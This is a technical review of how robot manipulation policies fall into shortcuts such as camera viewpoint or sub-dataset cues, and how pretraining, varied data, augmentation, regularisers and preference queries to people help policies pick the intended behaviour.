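In simulation, protecting the vision-language model's knowledge made little difference to the success rate with new objects, while pretraining the action expert raised it by 28 percentage points. On a real arm, with 30 demonstrations for each task, the two-stage policy succeeded in 61 of 80 attempts with new objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. The simulated comparison is better evidence for the method, because π0.5 also differs from the two-stage policy in design and earlier training.

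Lin and colleagues withhold the images instead of the instructions. In the first stage of their latent interface training, the action expert receives the instruction, the robot's current state and the gripper's target pose at the end of each short movement. In the second stage, images can influence the expert only through 100 learned vectors, the latent interface. These vectors must also predict the gripper's final pose, which makes them more likely to carry the spatial information the movement needs.

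This method raised the average score on LIBERO-Plus for all four policies. The gains ranged from 3.9 percentage points for ImageWAM, which reached 86.9%, to 10.7 for π0.5, which reached 79.7%. Most of the improvement concerned vision. Success with reworded instructions rose by 19 points for π0.5 but changed by less than 3 for each of the other policies.

The restricted path for images appears to matter. Giving MolmoAct2's action expert direct access to the visual features as well barely changed its standard LIBERO score (from 94.10% to 94.25%) but lowered its LIBERO-Plus score from 71.9% to 67.7%.

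On a real robot, the method raised success across three tasks from 53% to 70% in new lighting, from 30% to 47% with a different camera setup and from 50% to 63% with extra objects on the table. These figures are uncertain because the robot attempted each task only ten times per condition. In each condition, only one task accounted for the overall gain, while combined success on the other two fell. With extra objects, for example, successful egg transfers rose from two to nine out of ten, while successes on the other two tasks fell from 13 to 10 out of 20.

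Latent interface training would not resolve the ambiguity about the cup and saucer. The gripper's final pose is the same whether the policy follows the cup or the saucer under it, so training to predict that pose favours neither object. The method limits the influence of details unrelated to where the hand should go, but it cannot determine which of two objects in the same place is the target.

### Higher success, fewer solutions or the right one

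Pretraining can raise average success without narrowing the set of solutions that fit the training data. Even when it does narrow the set, it may not select the intended solution, so each of these effects needs separate evidence.

The usual comparisons are weak evidence that pretraining raises average success. In the LIBERO scores that Wei and colleagues collected, Diffusion Policy averages 72.4%, OpenVLA 76.5% and π0.5 96.9%, but these policies differ in far more than their pretraining. MINERVA does well on the same test without a large vision-language model. The evidence for pretraining the action expert is more direct. With familiar viewpoints, SmolVLA succeeded in 62% of attempts when its action expert was pretrained, compared with 34% when the expert started from random weights.

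The effect of pretrained visual features is harder to isolate. The clearest test would be to train the same network on the same demonstrations, once from pretrained visual weights and once from random ones, and then change the scene. The experiments by Gerigk, Xu, Lin and their colleagues all start from pretrained backbones. Gerigk and colleagues replaced one backbone with another, but this also changed the size and design of the network. These studies show that the choice of pretrained model matters, but not how much robustness its visual pretraining adds.

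To find out whether pretraining narrows the solution set, researchers have to train several seeds and compare them on a stress test. One model's fall from over 90% to zero on a benchmark does not show that several solutions fit the training data equally well, because the wrong cue may have predicted the training actions better, or the robot may never have learned to reach the new positions. The evidence is stronger when researchers find another policy that does about as well in familiar conditions and better in new ones. Scrubbing produced such a policy for π0. Success fell only from 70% to 69% with familiar viewpoints and rose from 0% to 48% with swapped viewpoints.

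Without scrubbing, all three seeds of π0 agreed almost completely, but they agreed on following the viewpoint. The seeds of SmolVLA with the older vision-language model disagreed much more, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points in how often they went for the wrong bowl. So pretraining doesn't reliably make the solution unique, and when it does, the solution may be wrong. Seeds may also agree because they start from the same pretrained weights, just as cup-and-saucer policies agree when they all start near zero.

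Some evidence suggests that pretraining can favour the intended solution. In another test by Gerigk and colleagues, the background colour matched the instruction to place a block on the left or right. When the two conflicted, SmolVLA never followed the background if its action expert was pretrained, and always did if the expert was untrained. But the pretrained version completed only 5% of these tasks correctly. The two-stage policy's 84% success with objects absent from that test's demonstrations is more encouraging, because much of the knowledge needed to recognise them by name probably came from earlier training.

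## When does different data settle what priors leave open?

New data can break a tie between policies only if it covers a situation where they would act differently. In the cup-and-saucer example, more demonstrations with the cup on its saucer would leave the policies tied, while one with the saucer moved aside would favour the policy that follows the cup.

The green-ball recordings illustrate this on a real arm. When Cowling increased the training set from 12 to 200 demonstrations, the median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball fell from 19 mm to 5 mm. The extra recordings covered the ball's possible positions more densely, but they did not resolve the ambiguity about its colour because the colour never varied.

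A wrong cue takes more data to overcome when it predicts better than the right one. Suppose a policy learns from 200 demonstrations with green balls, and the gripper hides the ball's shape in one out of twenty. Relying on shape then causes ten errors, while relying on colour causes none. It would take at least 11 added demonstrations with red balls before relying on shape caused fewer total errors than relying on colour.

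### Datasets made of separate parts

The largest robot datasets vary a great deal overall but much less within each part. Open X-Embodiment (OXE) contains over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories, each with its own robots, rooms and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets and found that only 165 of 182,158 tasks overlapped between them. A policy can therefore learn to recognise a sub-dataset by its room or camera angle and repeat the tasks recorded there. When the researchers told three OXE-trained policies in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

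Xing and colleagues model this with two variables. The task-relevant factor $u$ could be the instruction, and the irrelevant factor $v$ could be the camera viewpoint. The entropy $H$ of a factor is the average number of bits needed to specify its value, so four equally likely values have an entropy of 2 bits. The mutual information $I(u,v)$ is the number of bits that one factor reveals about the other. The researchers divide it by the average of the two entropies:

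$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

The result is 0 when the factors are independent and 1 when each determines the other.

Suppose there are two sub-datasets of equal size that share no instructions and no viewpoints, and that the two factors are independent within each. Specifying an instruction takes one bit for the sub-dataset, plus the bits needed to pick out the instruction within it:

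$$H(u) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(H(u_1)+H(u_2)\big)$$

The same holds for $v$. A viewpoint reveals which sub-dataset an episode came from and nothing else about the instruction, so $I(u,v)$ is exactly 1 bit. If $C$ is the sum of the four entropies within the sub-datasets, then $H(u)+H(v) = 2 + C/2$, and

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2}{2+C/2} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

When each sub-dataset has one instruction and one viewpoint, $C$ is 0 and the dependence is 1. When each has four equally likely instructions and four equally likely viewpoints, $C$ is 8 and the dependence falls to 1/3.

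The tie remains despite this fall, because the mutual information is still 1 bit. A policy could use the viewpoint to identify the sub-dataset and the words only to choose among that sub-dataset's four instructions. It would fit all the data but fail when someone gave it one laboratory's instruction in front of the other's camera. Variety does rule out a policy that ignores the words altogether, which would be wrong three times out of four. A network that has to process the words anyway may gain little from using the viewpoint too, depending on its inductive bias.

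Data can remove the tie only if the sub-datasets share values. Xing and colleagues derive an upper limit on the dependence that falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the sub-datasets share every value. The actual dependence can exceed this limit if shared values occur at different rates. Suppose two laboratories use the same two instructions and the same two cameras. One asks for the cup in 90% of its demonstrations and uses the left camera in 90%, while the other does each in 10%. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the cup is requested in 82% of the left camera's demonstrations, and the actual dependence is 0.32. The instruction is still the better cue, because the viewpoint suggests the wrong instruction in 18% of demonstrations.

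Dependence can also be low because a factor never varies in the data. If every demonstration uses the same camera position, the viewpoint cannot predict anything and the dependence is zero, but the data don't determine what the policy will do when someone moves the camera. Xing and colleagues recommend fixing the factors that are unimportant or hard to vary and systematically varying the others. Fixing a factor is safe only if it will also stay fixed when people use the robot.

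### Viewpoints and bowls in simulation

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, on tasks where the robot moves a bowl from one of ten places to a plate. In training, they paired one range of viewpoints with one set of bowl positions and another range with another set, then swapped the pairings for the test. They trained Diffusion Policy and MiniVLA from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained π0. People watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly did the task that matched the viewpoint in training, 0.5 if the behaviour was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction. The shortcut score is the average of these scores.

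Widening the viewpoint ranges, or moving them closer together, reduced the shortcut score of all three policies and raised their success rates above zero. Adding more bowl positions also helped the two policies that receive instructions, but it did not help Diffusion Policy, which receives none. As conditions improved, the policies stopped following the viewpoint before they began to succeed at the right task.

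The experiment does not fully separate variety from distance. Widening two ranges around fixed centres also brings their edges closer together, so the swapped viewpoints become more familiar. The researchers also chose settings near the point where each policy's behaviour changed. The results therefore show the direction of the effect but not how often it would matter elsewhere.

More variety made performance worse when it was tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 by giving every task its own, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests dropped to zero. By their measure, if each of two viewpoints covers five tasks, the four entropies add up to 4.64 bits and the dependence is 0.46. The dependence rises to 1 when each of the ten tasks has its own viewpoint, because the viewpoint then identifies the task exactly. Some real sub-datasets have the same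 flaw. In one recorded at Berkeley, the task changed over time, and so did the background as people moved around.

### A third object in front of both cameras

The real-robot test used a small arm and two cameras. In 20 demonstrations filmed by the left camera, the robot put a bag of tissues on a plate, and in 20 filmed by the right camera it put a bag of snacks there. Both bags were always on the table. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then swapped the cameras.

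| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With synthetic images from the other camera's viewpoint | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object adds a factor that changes while the camera stays the same, so a policy that follows only the camera no longer fits the data. If half of each camera's demonstrations show the new object, the dependence between instruction and viewpoint falls from 1 to 0.4.

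However, one wrong policy still fits every demonstration. It picks up the third object when told to, and otherwise chooses between the two bags by camera viewpoint. Training did not produce this policy, probably because of a simplicity bias, since following the instruction every time is simpler than combining two rules. If the researchers had also filmed each bag with the other camera, the data alone would have ruled this policy out.

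The robot made ten attempts for each pairing, so the difference between 75% and 55% could easily be chance. The improvement from 20% to 75% is much less likely to be chance. The comparison also lacks a version trained on extra demonstrations of the original pairings, so the gain could come partly from having more data, although those extra demonstrations would not have penalised the shortcut.

### Which factors to vary

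Demonstrating every combination of factors quickly becomes impractical, since five factors with four values each give 1,024 combinations. Starting from one base setting and changing a single factor at a time requires only 16 settings. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) calls this strategy L, after the shape it makes on a grid of two factors. In the paper's Stair strategy, each change stays in place while the next factor changes, so the demonstrations cover more varied combinations for about the same effort.

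Both strategies assume that a policy can combine what it has learned about each factor separately. On a real robot, a policy trained on data from such a strategy succeeded in 59 of 90 settings with new combinations, while one trained on the same number of demonstrations without deliberate variation succeeded in 22. In entirely new environments, the success rates were 77.5% with deliberate variation and 2.5% without it. The gains also depended on BridgeData V2, a large set of earlier robot recordings. When Gao and colleagues left it out, the policy trained on varied demonstrations succeeded in only 28 of the 90 settings, and its success rate in new environments fell to 27.5%.

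Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, measured which part of an instruction a policy follows when the demonstrations don't settle it. They fine-tuned six pretrained policies on data that confounded two parts of the instruction, for example by making every star blue and every cup red. They then asked for a blue cup when the table held only a blue star and a red cup. Of the attempts that went for one of the two, π0.5 followed the colour in 79% and π0 in 71%. All six policies followed colour more often than object type, and size was usually the weaker cue in any pairing.

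Qi and colleagues used this ranking to decide what to demonstrate. Their strategy takes one value of a neglected factor, such as a verb, and shows it with every value of the dominant one, alongside a Stair-like set of combinations. With equal numbers of demonstrations, it matched or beat L and random selection in most simulated tests, and it beat them by 10 percentage points when colour competed with object type. When all five factors varied, 400 demonstrations chosen this way led to better results than 800 chosen by either alternative. The main exception was a test with verbs and sizes, where π0.5 succeeded in 51% of attempts with this strategy and 68% with random selection. The researchers suggest that size is hard to learn even with more examples, because it depends on comparing objects.

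An engineer can look for some ties between scene and instruction before training a policy. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) describes a classifier for predicting the instruction from one randomly chosen image. The image left almost no uncertainty about the instruction in LIBERO, but much more in a pick-and-place dataset the researchers designed. *LangForce* (2026) recommends collecting scenes in which several instructions would make sense. It warns that shortcuts can persist even in broader data, wherever a particular scene still predicts the task.

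Sometimes the training data already contains the necessary demonstrations, but too few of them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book out horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training data, demonstrations with white backgrounds usually showed horizontal pulls. In tests against a white background, Diffusion Policy often pulled horizontally and knocked the upper book down, succeeding in 44% of attempts. Identifying the demonstrations responsible for the failures and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%. Rebalancing would not have helped if every demonstration with a white background had shown a horizontal pull, since there would have been no counterexamples to give more weight.

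### More scenes or more demonstrations

Studies that vary whole rooms and objects also find that the number of different situations matters more than the number of demonstrations. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) summarises the largest of them, by Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), which used over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and more than 15,000 robot attempts. Performance stopped improving at about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of a room and an object. A policy trained in 32 rooms, with a different object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded about 90% of the time with new objects in new rooms. *HubEgo-100K* also cites a 2025 experiment by Black and colleagues that kept the amount of data constant and spread it over 3 to 104 locations. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally rose with the number of locations. Results in *EgoVerse* (2026), which uses recordings of people at work,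 suggest that new scenes help more than further recordings in the same ones, beyond a certain amount of data. This evidence is weaker because it concerns prediction error rather than success on a robot.

Varied training data sometimes improves generalisation only for the factor that was varied. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports training on one object in up to 16 scenes with two methods. Success in new scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one method and 31 with the other. With new objects, success under both methods fell below that of the starting policy, although one method recovered as the number of scenes grew. Training on eight objects, with one scene each, eventually improved success with new objects under the better method.

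Adding variety within one factor also has diminishing returns. In simulated grasping for a prosthetic hand, *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026) found that increasing the number of training objects from 10 to 100 raised success with unfamiliar objects from 26.8% to 42.2%, with little gain beyond about 75 objects.

*Geometric Entropy* (2026) reports that performance first rises and then falls as the demonstrated paths become more diverse. This fits the idea that data helps by breaking ties. Changing the tablecloth while the action stays the same shows that the tablecloth is irrelevant, whereas showing five ways round the same obstacle gives the policy five correct answers for nearly the same observation.

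### Augmentation as a prior

Data augmentation creates new training examples by altering existing ones, which takes far less work than recording more. If an engineer edits the camera images so that the saucer appears 10 cm to the left or right of the cup, and keeps the recorded action, training on the edited copies penalises the policy for relying on the saucer, just as a real demonstration with the saucer moved would.

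Augmentation acts as a prior, even though it enters training as data. In a real demonstration, the person shows the correct action, and if they wanted the saucer, their hand would follow it. In the edited copies, the engineer has assumed that moving the saucer does not change the correct action. If that assumption is wrong, the copies will train the robot to reach for the cup with as much confidence as if it were right.

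*RoboAug* (2026) states the assumption as an equation for the ideal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(x_{\text{task}}, x_{\text{scene}}) = \pi^*(x_{\text{task}}, x'_{\text{scene}})$$

The right action must stay the same when the scene changes from $x_{\text{scene}}$ to $x'_{\text{scene}}$. In the paper, this is a modelling assumption about the chosen changes and doesn't extend to every change to a room. Randomly recolouring the balls would be sensible for a robot that should collect all of them, but it would make Cowling's task impossible because only colour identifies the target.

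Some augmentations change the action as well, such as rotating the scene and the movement together. Huang and colleagues, for example, encourage symmetry in *Pix2Act* through augmentation instead of building it into the network. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) lists validity among the requirements for any augmentation. A rotated copy is valid only if the robot could make the rotated movement and would get the corresponding result.

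Tests on real robots suggest that well-chosen augmentation helps. *Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and Choghari, 2026) generated new surroundings and table surfaces while keeping the robot, the task objects and the actions unchanged. Replacing half of the real demonstrations with these versions raised overall success on three tasks in tests with distracting objects or a changed work surface. Xing and colleagues had filmed a banana with one camera and background and a watermelon with another. Digitally swapping the fruits between the images reduced π0's shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot. In a simulator with other objects, a similar method reduced it only from 1.0 to 0.68.

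*Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization* (2025) reports that success under new camera perspectives rose with both the number of simulated environments and the number of altered versions of each situation. With ten altered versions of each situation, increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 raised success from 27% to 43%. With 10,000 environments, increasing the number of altered versions from 5 to 20 raised success from 38% to 48%.

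### How closely RageVLA's rules match the test

Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, used augmentation on a much larger scale for LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark on which π0.5 mostly failed once objects moved or the task changed. They cut LIBERO's demonstrations into phases, such as approaching and grasping, and moved each phase along with the object it concerned. They replayed every new movement in a simulator and kept only those that completed the task. This turned 50 human demonstrations for each of 130 tasks into 132,610 training episodes.

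The resulting policy has 0.21 billion parameters. It scored 72% on LIBERO-PRO, while π0.5, the best earlier VLA on the leaderboard, scored 53%. The table compares each kind of test with the rule used to create the training data. The scores are averages over the benchmark's four groups of tasks.

| Change in the test | Matching change in RageVLA's training data | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
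| Objects swap places | Objects and furniture placed at random | 21% | 59% |
| New goal in a familiar scene | Tasks moved into other LIBERO scenes | 1% | 52% |
| Task moved to a living-room table | Tasks moved to every suitable LIBERO room and surface | 53% | 86% |
| Reworded instruction | 20 paraphrases of each instruction | 96% | 93% |
| Different object appearance | None | 96% | 72% |

Singh and Kanjilal took no layouts or instructions from LIBERO-PRO and describe their rules as general, but the rules cover four of the benchmark's five kinds of change. Random placement can produce the swapped layouts, and the living-room table is one of the surfaces in the training data. The policy did much worse than π0.5 on changes in appearance, the one factor that no rule varied. The overall score is therefore good evidence that varying the right factors works, but weaker evidence that the policy would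 cope with a change its designers did not anticipate.

The gap on new goals is also smaller than it appears in the table. LIBERO-PRO's usual software can give a policy the old instruction while checking for the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal gave their own policy the new instruction, and π0.5 scored 26% in an independent test that did the same.

A further test suggests that the policy uses the positions of objects instead of replaying memorised movements. A separate network, trained with labels from the simulator, gives it a list of the objects and their positions. When the researchers shuffled the positions in that list but left the camera images unchanged, success in the original LIBERO-Object scenes fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. When they moved the target object 28 cm along one side of the table, RageVLA succeeded in 86.5% of attempts and π0.5 in 10.5%.

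Singh and Kanjilal did not test the augmented data and the object list separately, so the contribution of each is unknown. All the results come from one training seed in simulation. Some of the rules required judgement about meaning. For example, if an instruction mentioned "the bowl next to the plate", the objects could move only slightly, because a larger move would have made the description false.

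### Adding a regulariser to varied data

Xing and colleagues changed only the data, and left for future work whether regularisers, other training objectives or different architectures would resist the same shortcuts. Kim, Kim and colleagues later tried a regulariser on the LIBERO test with swapped viewpoints (*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, 2026). Their method, DILL, first trains one encoder to give the same output for two altered versions of a video clip, and another to recognise the alteration. The policy then learns to predict the first encoder's output for the next few moments, and is penalised if its own features depend on the second encoder's output.

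With DILL, success under swapped viewpoints rose from 0% to 58%, and the shortcut score fell from 0.73 to 0.05. But the policy without DILL had not trained on the altered clips, so this comparison does not isolate the regulariser's effect. A test on LIBERO-Plus is more informative because both policies had the same architecture and altered data. They succeeded about equally often in the original scenes, 82.0% without DILL and 81.6% with it. When the camera, lighting, background or image noise changed, success averaged 38.2% without DILL and 69.1% with it.

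The regulariser therefore selected a better policy from those that perform about equally well in familiar scenes, which the altered data alone had not done. It still relied on the researchers' choice of alterations, which included changes to viewpoint, the appearance of the surroundings and image quality. The test changed much the same properties.

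## Can the robot ask a person which features matter?

Varied data and well-chosen penalties can help a robot distinguish the cup from the saucer, but only if an engineer foresees that it might confuse them. The robot could instead ask the person who gave the demonstrations. To do so, it needs some representation of what that person might want, which a cloned policy lacks because it only maps observations to actions. Inverse reinforcement learning provides one by inferring a reward that would explain the person's behaviour. The robot can then plan its own movements to earn that reward, even where copying the demonstrator's movements would fail.

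### One behaviour, many rewards

Ng and Russell (2000) point out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since no other behaviour would have earned more. They therefore prefer rewards under which departing from the demonstrated behaviour loses the most reward, and they add an L1 penalty to favour simple rewards. These preferences rule out the zero reward, but they don't determine whether the reward is for reaching the cup or the saucer. Both rewards are equally simple, and in the demonstrated scenes every departure loses the same amount under each.

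Many later methods assume that people choose good movements more often than bad ones, but not always. If $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures some feature of a path $\tau$, such as how far it stays from a laptop, and $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, the probability of demonstrating the path is

$$P(\tau\mid\theta)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\sum_i\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the person acts on their preferences. At zero they move at random, and at very high values they always choose the best path. Fixing $\beta$ above zero also rules out the zero reward, which would predict random movement and so fit purposeful demonstrations badly. The robot can now infer what the person wants, but only because the engineer has assumed how competent that person is.

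### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether a preference for simplicity could replace that assumption. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, they treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions, including any mistakes. An observer who knows neither has to infer both from behaviour alone.

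Suppose someone carries a cup of coffee across a table and passes very close to a laptop. Perhaps they wanted to keep the laptop safe but were concentrating on holding the cup upright. Their behaviour would look the same if they were planning perfectly for a reward that favoured exactly that path, if they always chose the worst possible action under the opposite reward, or if they had no goals and simply moved this way.

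A simplicity prior does not rule out these odd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. Given a program that reproduces the behaviour, a few more lines turn it into any of the odd explanations, so all of them are close to the shortest explanation possible. The sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe both a goal and a pattern of lapses, which together contain more information than the behaviour does, though their argument for this step is informal. Even a complete record of what the person would do in every situation would not help, because all the explanations predict the same record.

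They propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply. One such assumption is that people who say they regret an action usually did not want its result. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how much can be learned with modest assumptions of this kind. They trained a network to imitate the demonstrator's planning, assuming either that the demonstrator was close to optimal or that the rewards in some tasks were known. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the approximate planner's errors outweighed this benefit.

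For a robot arm, the problem is smaller than the theorem suggests. Engineers usually restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features, which excludes a reward for one exact path. Requiring $\beta$ to be positive excludes the possibility that the person always acts against their own interests. Only the doubt about the laptop remains, and a person could resolve it by answering a question, provided the robot can assume the answer is sincere.

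### When a feature varies between demonstrations

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study this doubt with a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. They give each feature its own $\beta_i$, which represents how much attention the person paid to it:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

The demonstrations provide information only about the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the laptop ($\theta_i=0$) or may not have been attending to it ($\beta_i=0$). In either case, the distance from the laptop will vary widely between demonstrations, which standard methods treat as a sign that the person does not care about the laptop.

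The robot starts by finding the features that vary too much. Suppose that in ten demonstrations the cup never tilts by more than two degrees but passes the laptop at anything from 10 to 50 cm. Whether that is a wide spread depends on the table and the task, so Merker and colleagues simulate demonstrators who pursue every possible subset of the features. This shows how much each feature typically varies when someone pursues it and when they don't. For each candidate set $S$ of neglected features, the robot then computes

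$$P(S\mid\sigma^2)\propto P(S)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2\mid o_i)$$

Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the observed variance of feature $i$, and $o_i$ is 0 if the feature belongs to $S$ and 1 otherwise. With four features there are 16 candidate sets, and the robot picks the most probable set.

A person may also neglect a feature because it is irrelevant, such as the distance from an apple. To avoid asking about such features, a language model first judges, for each feature, whether a typical person would expect clearly bad results if the robot ignored it. If not, the robot drops the feature. The robot then tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. When it combines the old and new demonstrations, it assumes that the person paid close attention to the laptop in the new ones and little in the old ones, and the reverse for the other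 features.

This procedure would probably not help with the cup and saucer. The hand ends at both in every demonstration, so neither distance varies and people seem to have taught both features well. The language model might discard the saucer, but the robot would have no reason to ask about it. The method detects features that people handled inconsistently, and two features that always agree show no such inconsistency.

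### What the demonstrations added

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. The demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, then up to five that addressed the robot's question. Merker and colleagues scored each learned reward by averaging the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest. Their method scored higher than asking about random features whenever a single feature was ignored, but its advantage varied more when two were ignored. Ignoring the height above the table did little harm, because paths that were good in other ways also tended to stay low.

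Twelve people then guided a real robot arm by hand, giving three demonstrations for each of two neglected features. Each person was asked in all three ways.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward score | Workload (0–100) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

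Only naming the feature improved the reward, and the difference was statistically significant. However, that was also the only condition in which the robot assumed different levels of attention in the old and new demonstrations. Without this assumption, the score after naming the feature fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When the robot made the assumption in all three, the differences between them were no longer significant. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that the question led people to demonstrate better. The gain came mostly from the assumption about what people were attending to, which the question made reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann would predict something close to this.

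People who heard the question mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and they handled the other features less consistently. People who watched the robot's current behaviour often misjudged which feature it had missed. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

The experiment tested only part of the original ambiguity. The researchers told every participant to keep the cup upright, low, and away from the laptop and from people, so no participant could treat the laptop as irrelevant. The robot also always named the right feature. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters and request demonstrations only if it does.

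### Choosing between two paths

Asking for another demonstration gives more work to someone who has already struggled to show everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, proposes an easier task in which the robot shows two paths and the person picks the better one. Before the first question, the method corrects the robot's beliefs using its existing diagnosis of which features the demonstrations taught well, neglected or had no reason to teach.

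The robot summarises what it inferred from the demonstrations as a Gaussian distribution over the feature weights, then edits that distribution separately for each group of features. The example below uses invented numbers, with each weight's standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Feature | Weight inferred from demonstrations | Diagnosis | Informed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | 0.6 ± 0.1 | Well taught | 0.6 ± 0.1 |
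| Distance from person | 0.1 ± 0.1 | Neglected | No value favoured |
| Distance from apple | 0.2 ± 0.1 | Irrelevant | 0 ± 0.105 |

The demonstrations make the robot fairly sure that the person's distance hardly matters, but only because the demonstrator was not paying attention to it. The informed prior discards that belief. The weight learned for the apple was probably a coincidence, so the prior pulls it towards zero. The strength of the pull depends on a language model, which judges each feature's relevance ten times. If nine of the ten judgements are "irrelevant", the pull is 90% as strong as the typical certainty about a well-taught feature, which gives the standard deviation of 0.105. Like the penalty that treated the cup and saucer differently, this prior is useful because it contains information about individual features.

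The robot then asks the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. If two paths differ only in their distance from the laptop, it can already predict the answer and would learn little. It would learn more by asking about two paths that pass the laptop at the same distance but pass the person at 20 cm and 60 cm. The robot may also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it.

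In two simulated scenes, the informed prior scored on average 13.0% higher after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten than the standard method, which also chooses informative questions but keeps the uncorrected beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. Correcting only the irrelevant features helped less, so much of the benefit came from discarding misleading beliefs about the neglected features. But if the robot wrongly labels a well-taught feature as neglected, it discards good information and has to recover it through questions.

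In a study with 12 people, the informed prior and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and they worked best together. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. As before, the researchers told participants what to want and gave the robot the correct diagnosis. Participants found comparing paths much less physically demanding (3.8 out of 100 in one study) than demonstrating them (31.7 in the other).

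In simulations where the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, the scores of robots that named it rose over the first few questions and then declined. This is a drawback of focusing on one feature, because a robot that asks only about the person's distance can learn that it matters, but not how much it matters compared with the laptop's. One participant was similarly unsure how to weigh the named feature against the others.

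### A knife, a stove and a cat

Merker and colleagues also tested the method in a kitchen, where a real arm had to carry a knife while keeping it away from a stove and a cat and not pointing the blade at the cat. The robot's list of features also included the distances to a mug, a Lego brick and a Rubik's cube, none of which mattered. In each test, the initial demonstrations had neglected one of the three relevant features. The robot learned in a simulation of the kitchen, and after ten questions the real arm carried out the highest-ranked paths.

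With the informed prior, the knife stayed clear of the stove and the cat and pointed away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. An oracle version, which received the correct diagnosis instead of inferring it, did the same. The standard method and randomly chosen questions also worked when the neglected feature was the direction of the blade. But after ten questions, both still carried the knife closer to the cat when the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove when they had neglected the stove.

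The difference arises partly because the robot could only ask about paths from a prepared collection. The blade pointed in many directions across these paths, but few of them stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so questions that would teach the robot to balance the two distances were rare. Merker and colleagues attribute this shortage of clear paths to the small kitchen and expect a larger one to allow more of them.

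The methods also look less different than their stove scores suggest. The robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so a path could run along the stove's edge and still count as fairly distant. A person who answers "further from the stove" probably means further from its edge. Even a correct answer can therefore mislead the robot if the robot's feature only roughly matches what the person has in mind.

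### Marking what matters during the demonstration

People can also indicate the relevant features before the robot has learned anything. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) lets demonstrators stick small printed markers on important objects and describe aloud what they are doing. Unlike recorded gaze, the markers show what the demonstrator deliberately chose as important.

The paper uses almost the same example as the cup and saucer, but with a bowl always beside the cup. It shows that infinitely many linear policies fit such demonstrations.

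CIVIL trains a policy in two phases. In the first, the robot blacks out everything in its camera images except the objects the person marked or mentioned. An encoder takes these images and learns features that must reproduce the markers' positions, while the policy learns to predict the person's actions. In the second phase, another network learns to produce the same features from the full images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech after training.

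That last step could bring the ambiguity back. If the bowl always stands beside the cup, a network can infer the cup's position from the bowl's and still produce the right features for every training image. Dai and colleagues reduce this risk with play data, extra images of marked objects in new arrangements. These images take less work than further demonstrations because nobody has to demonstrate an action, but someone still has to place the cup away from the bowl.

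In simulation, the robot learned to pick up a red block from 120 demonstrations in which the block was at the left or right of the table. When the block was in the middle, CIVIL almost always succeeded, while the alternatives succeeded less than 20% of the time. CIVIL had also received play data giving the block's position in random arrangements, so the result reflects these position labels as well as the marking.

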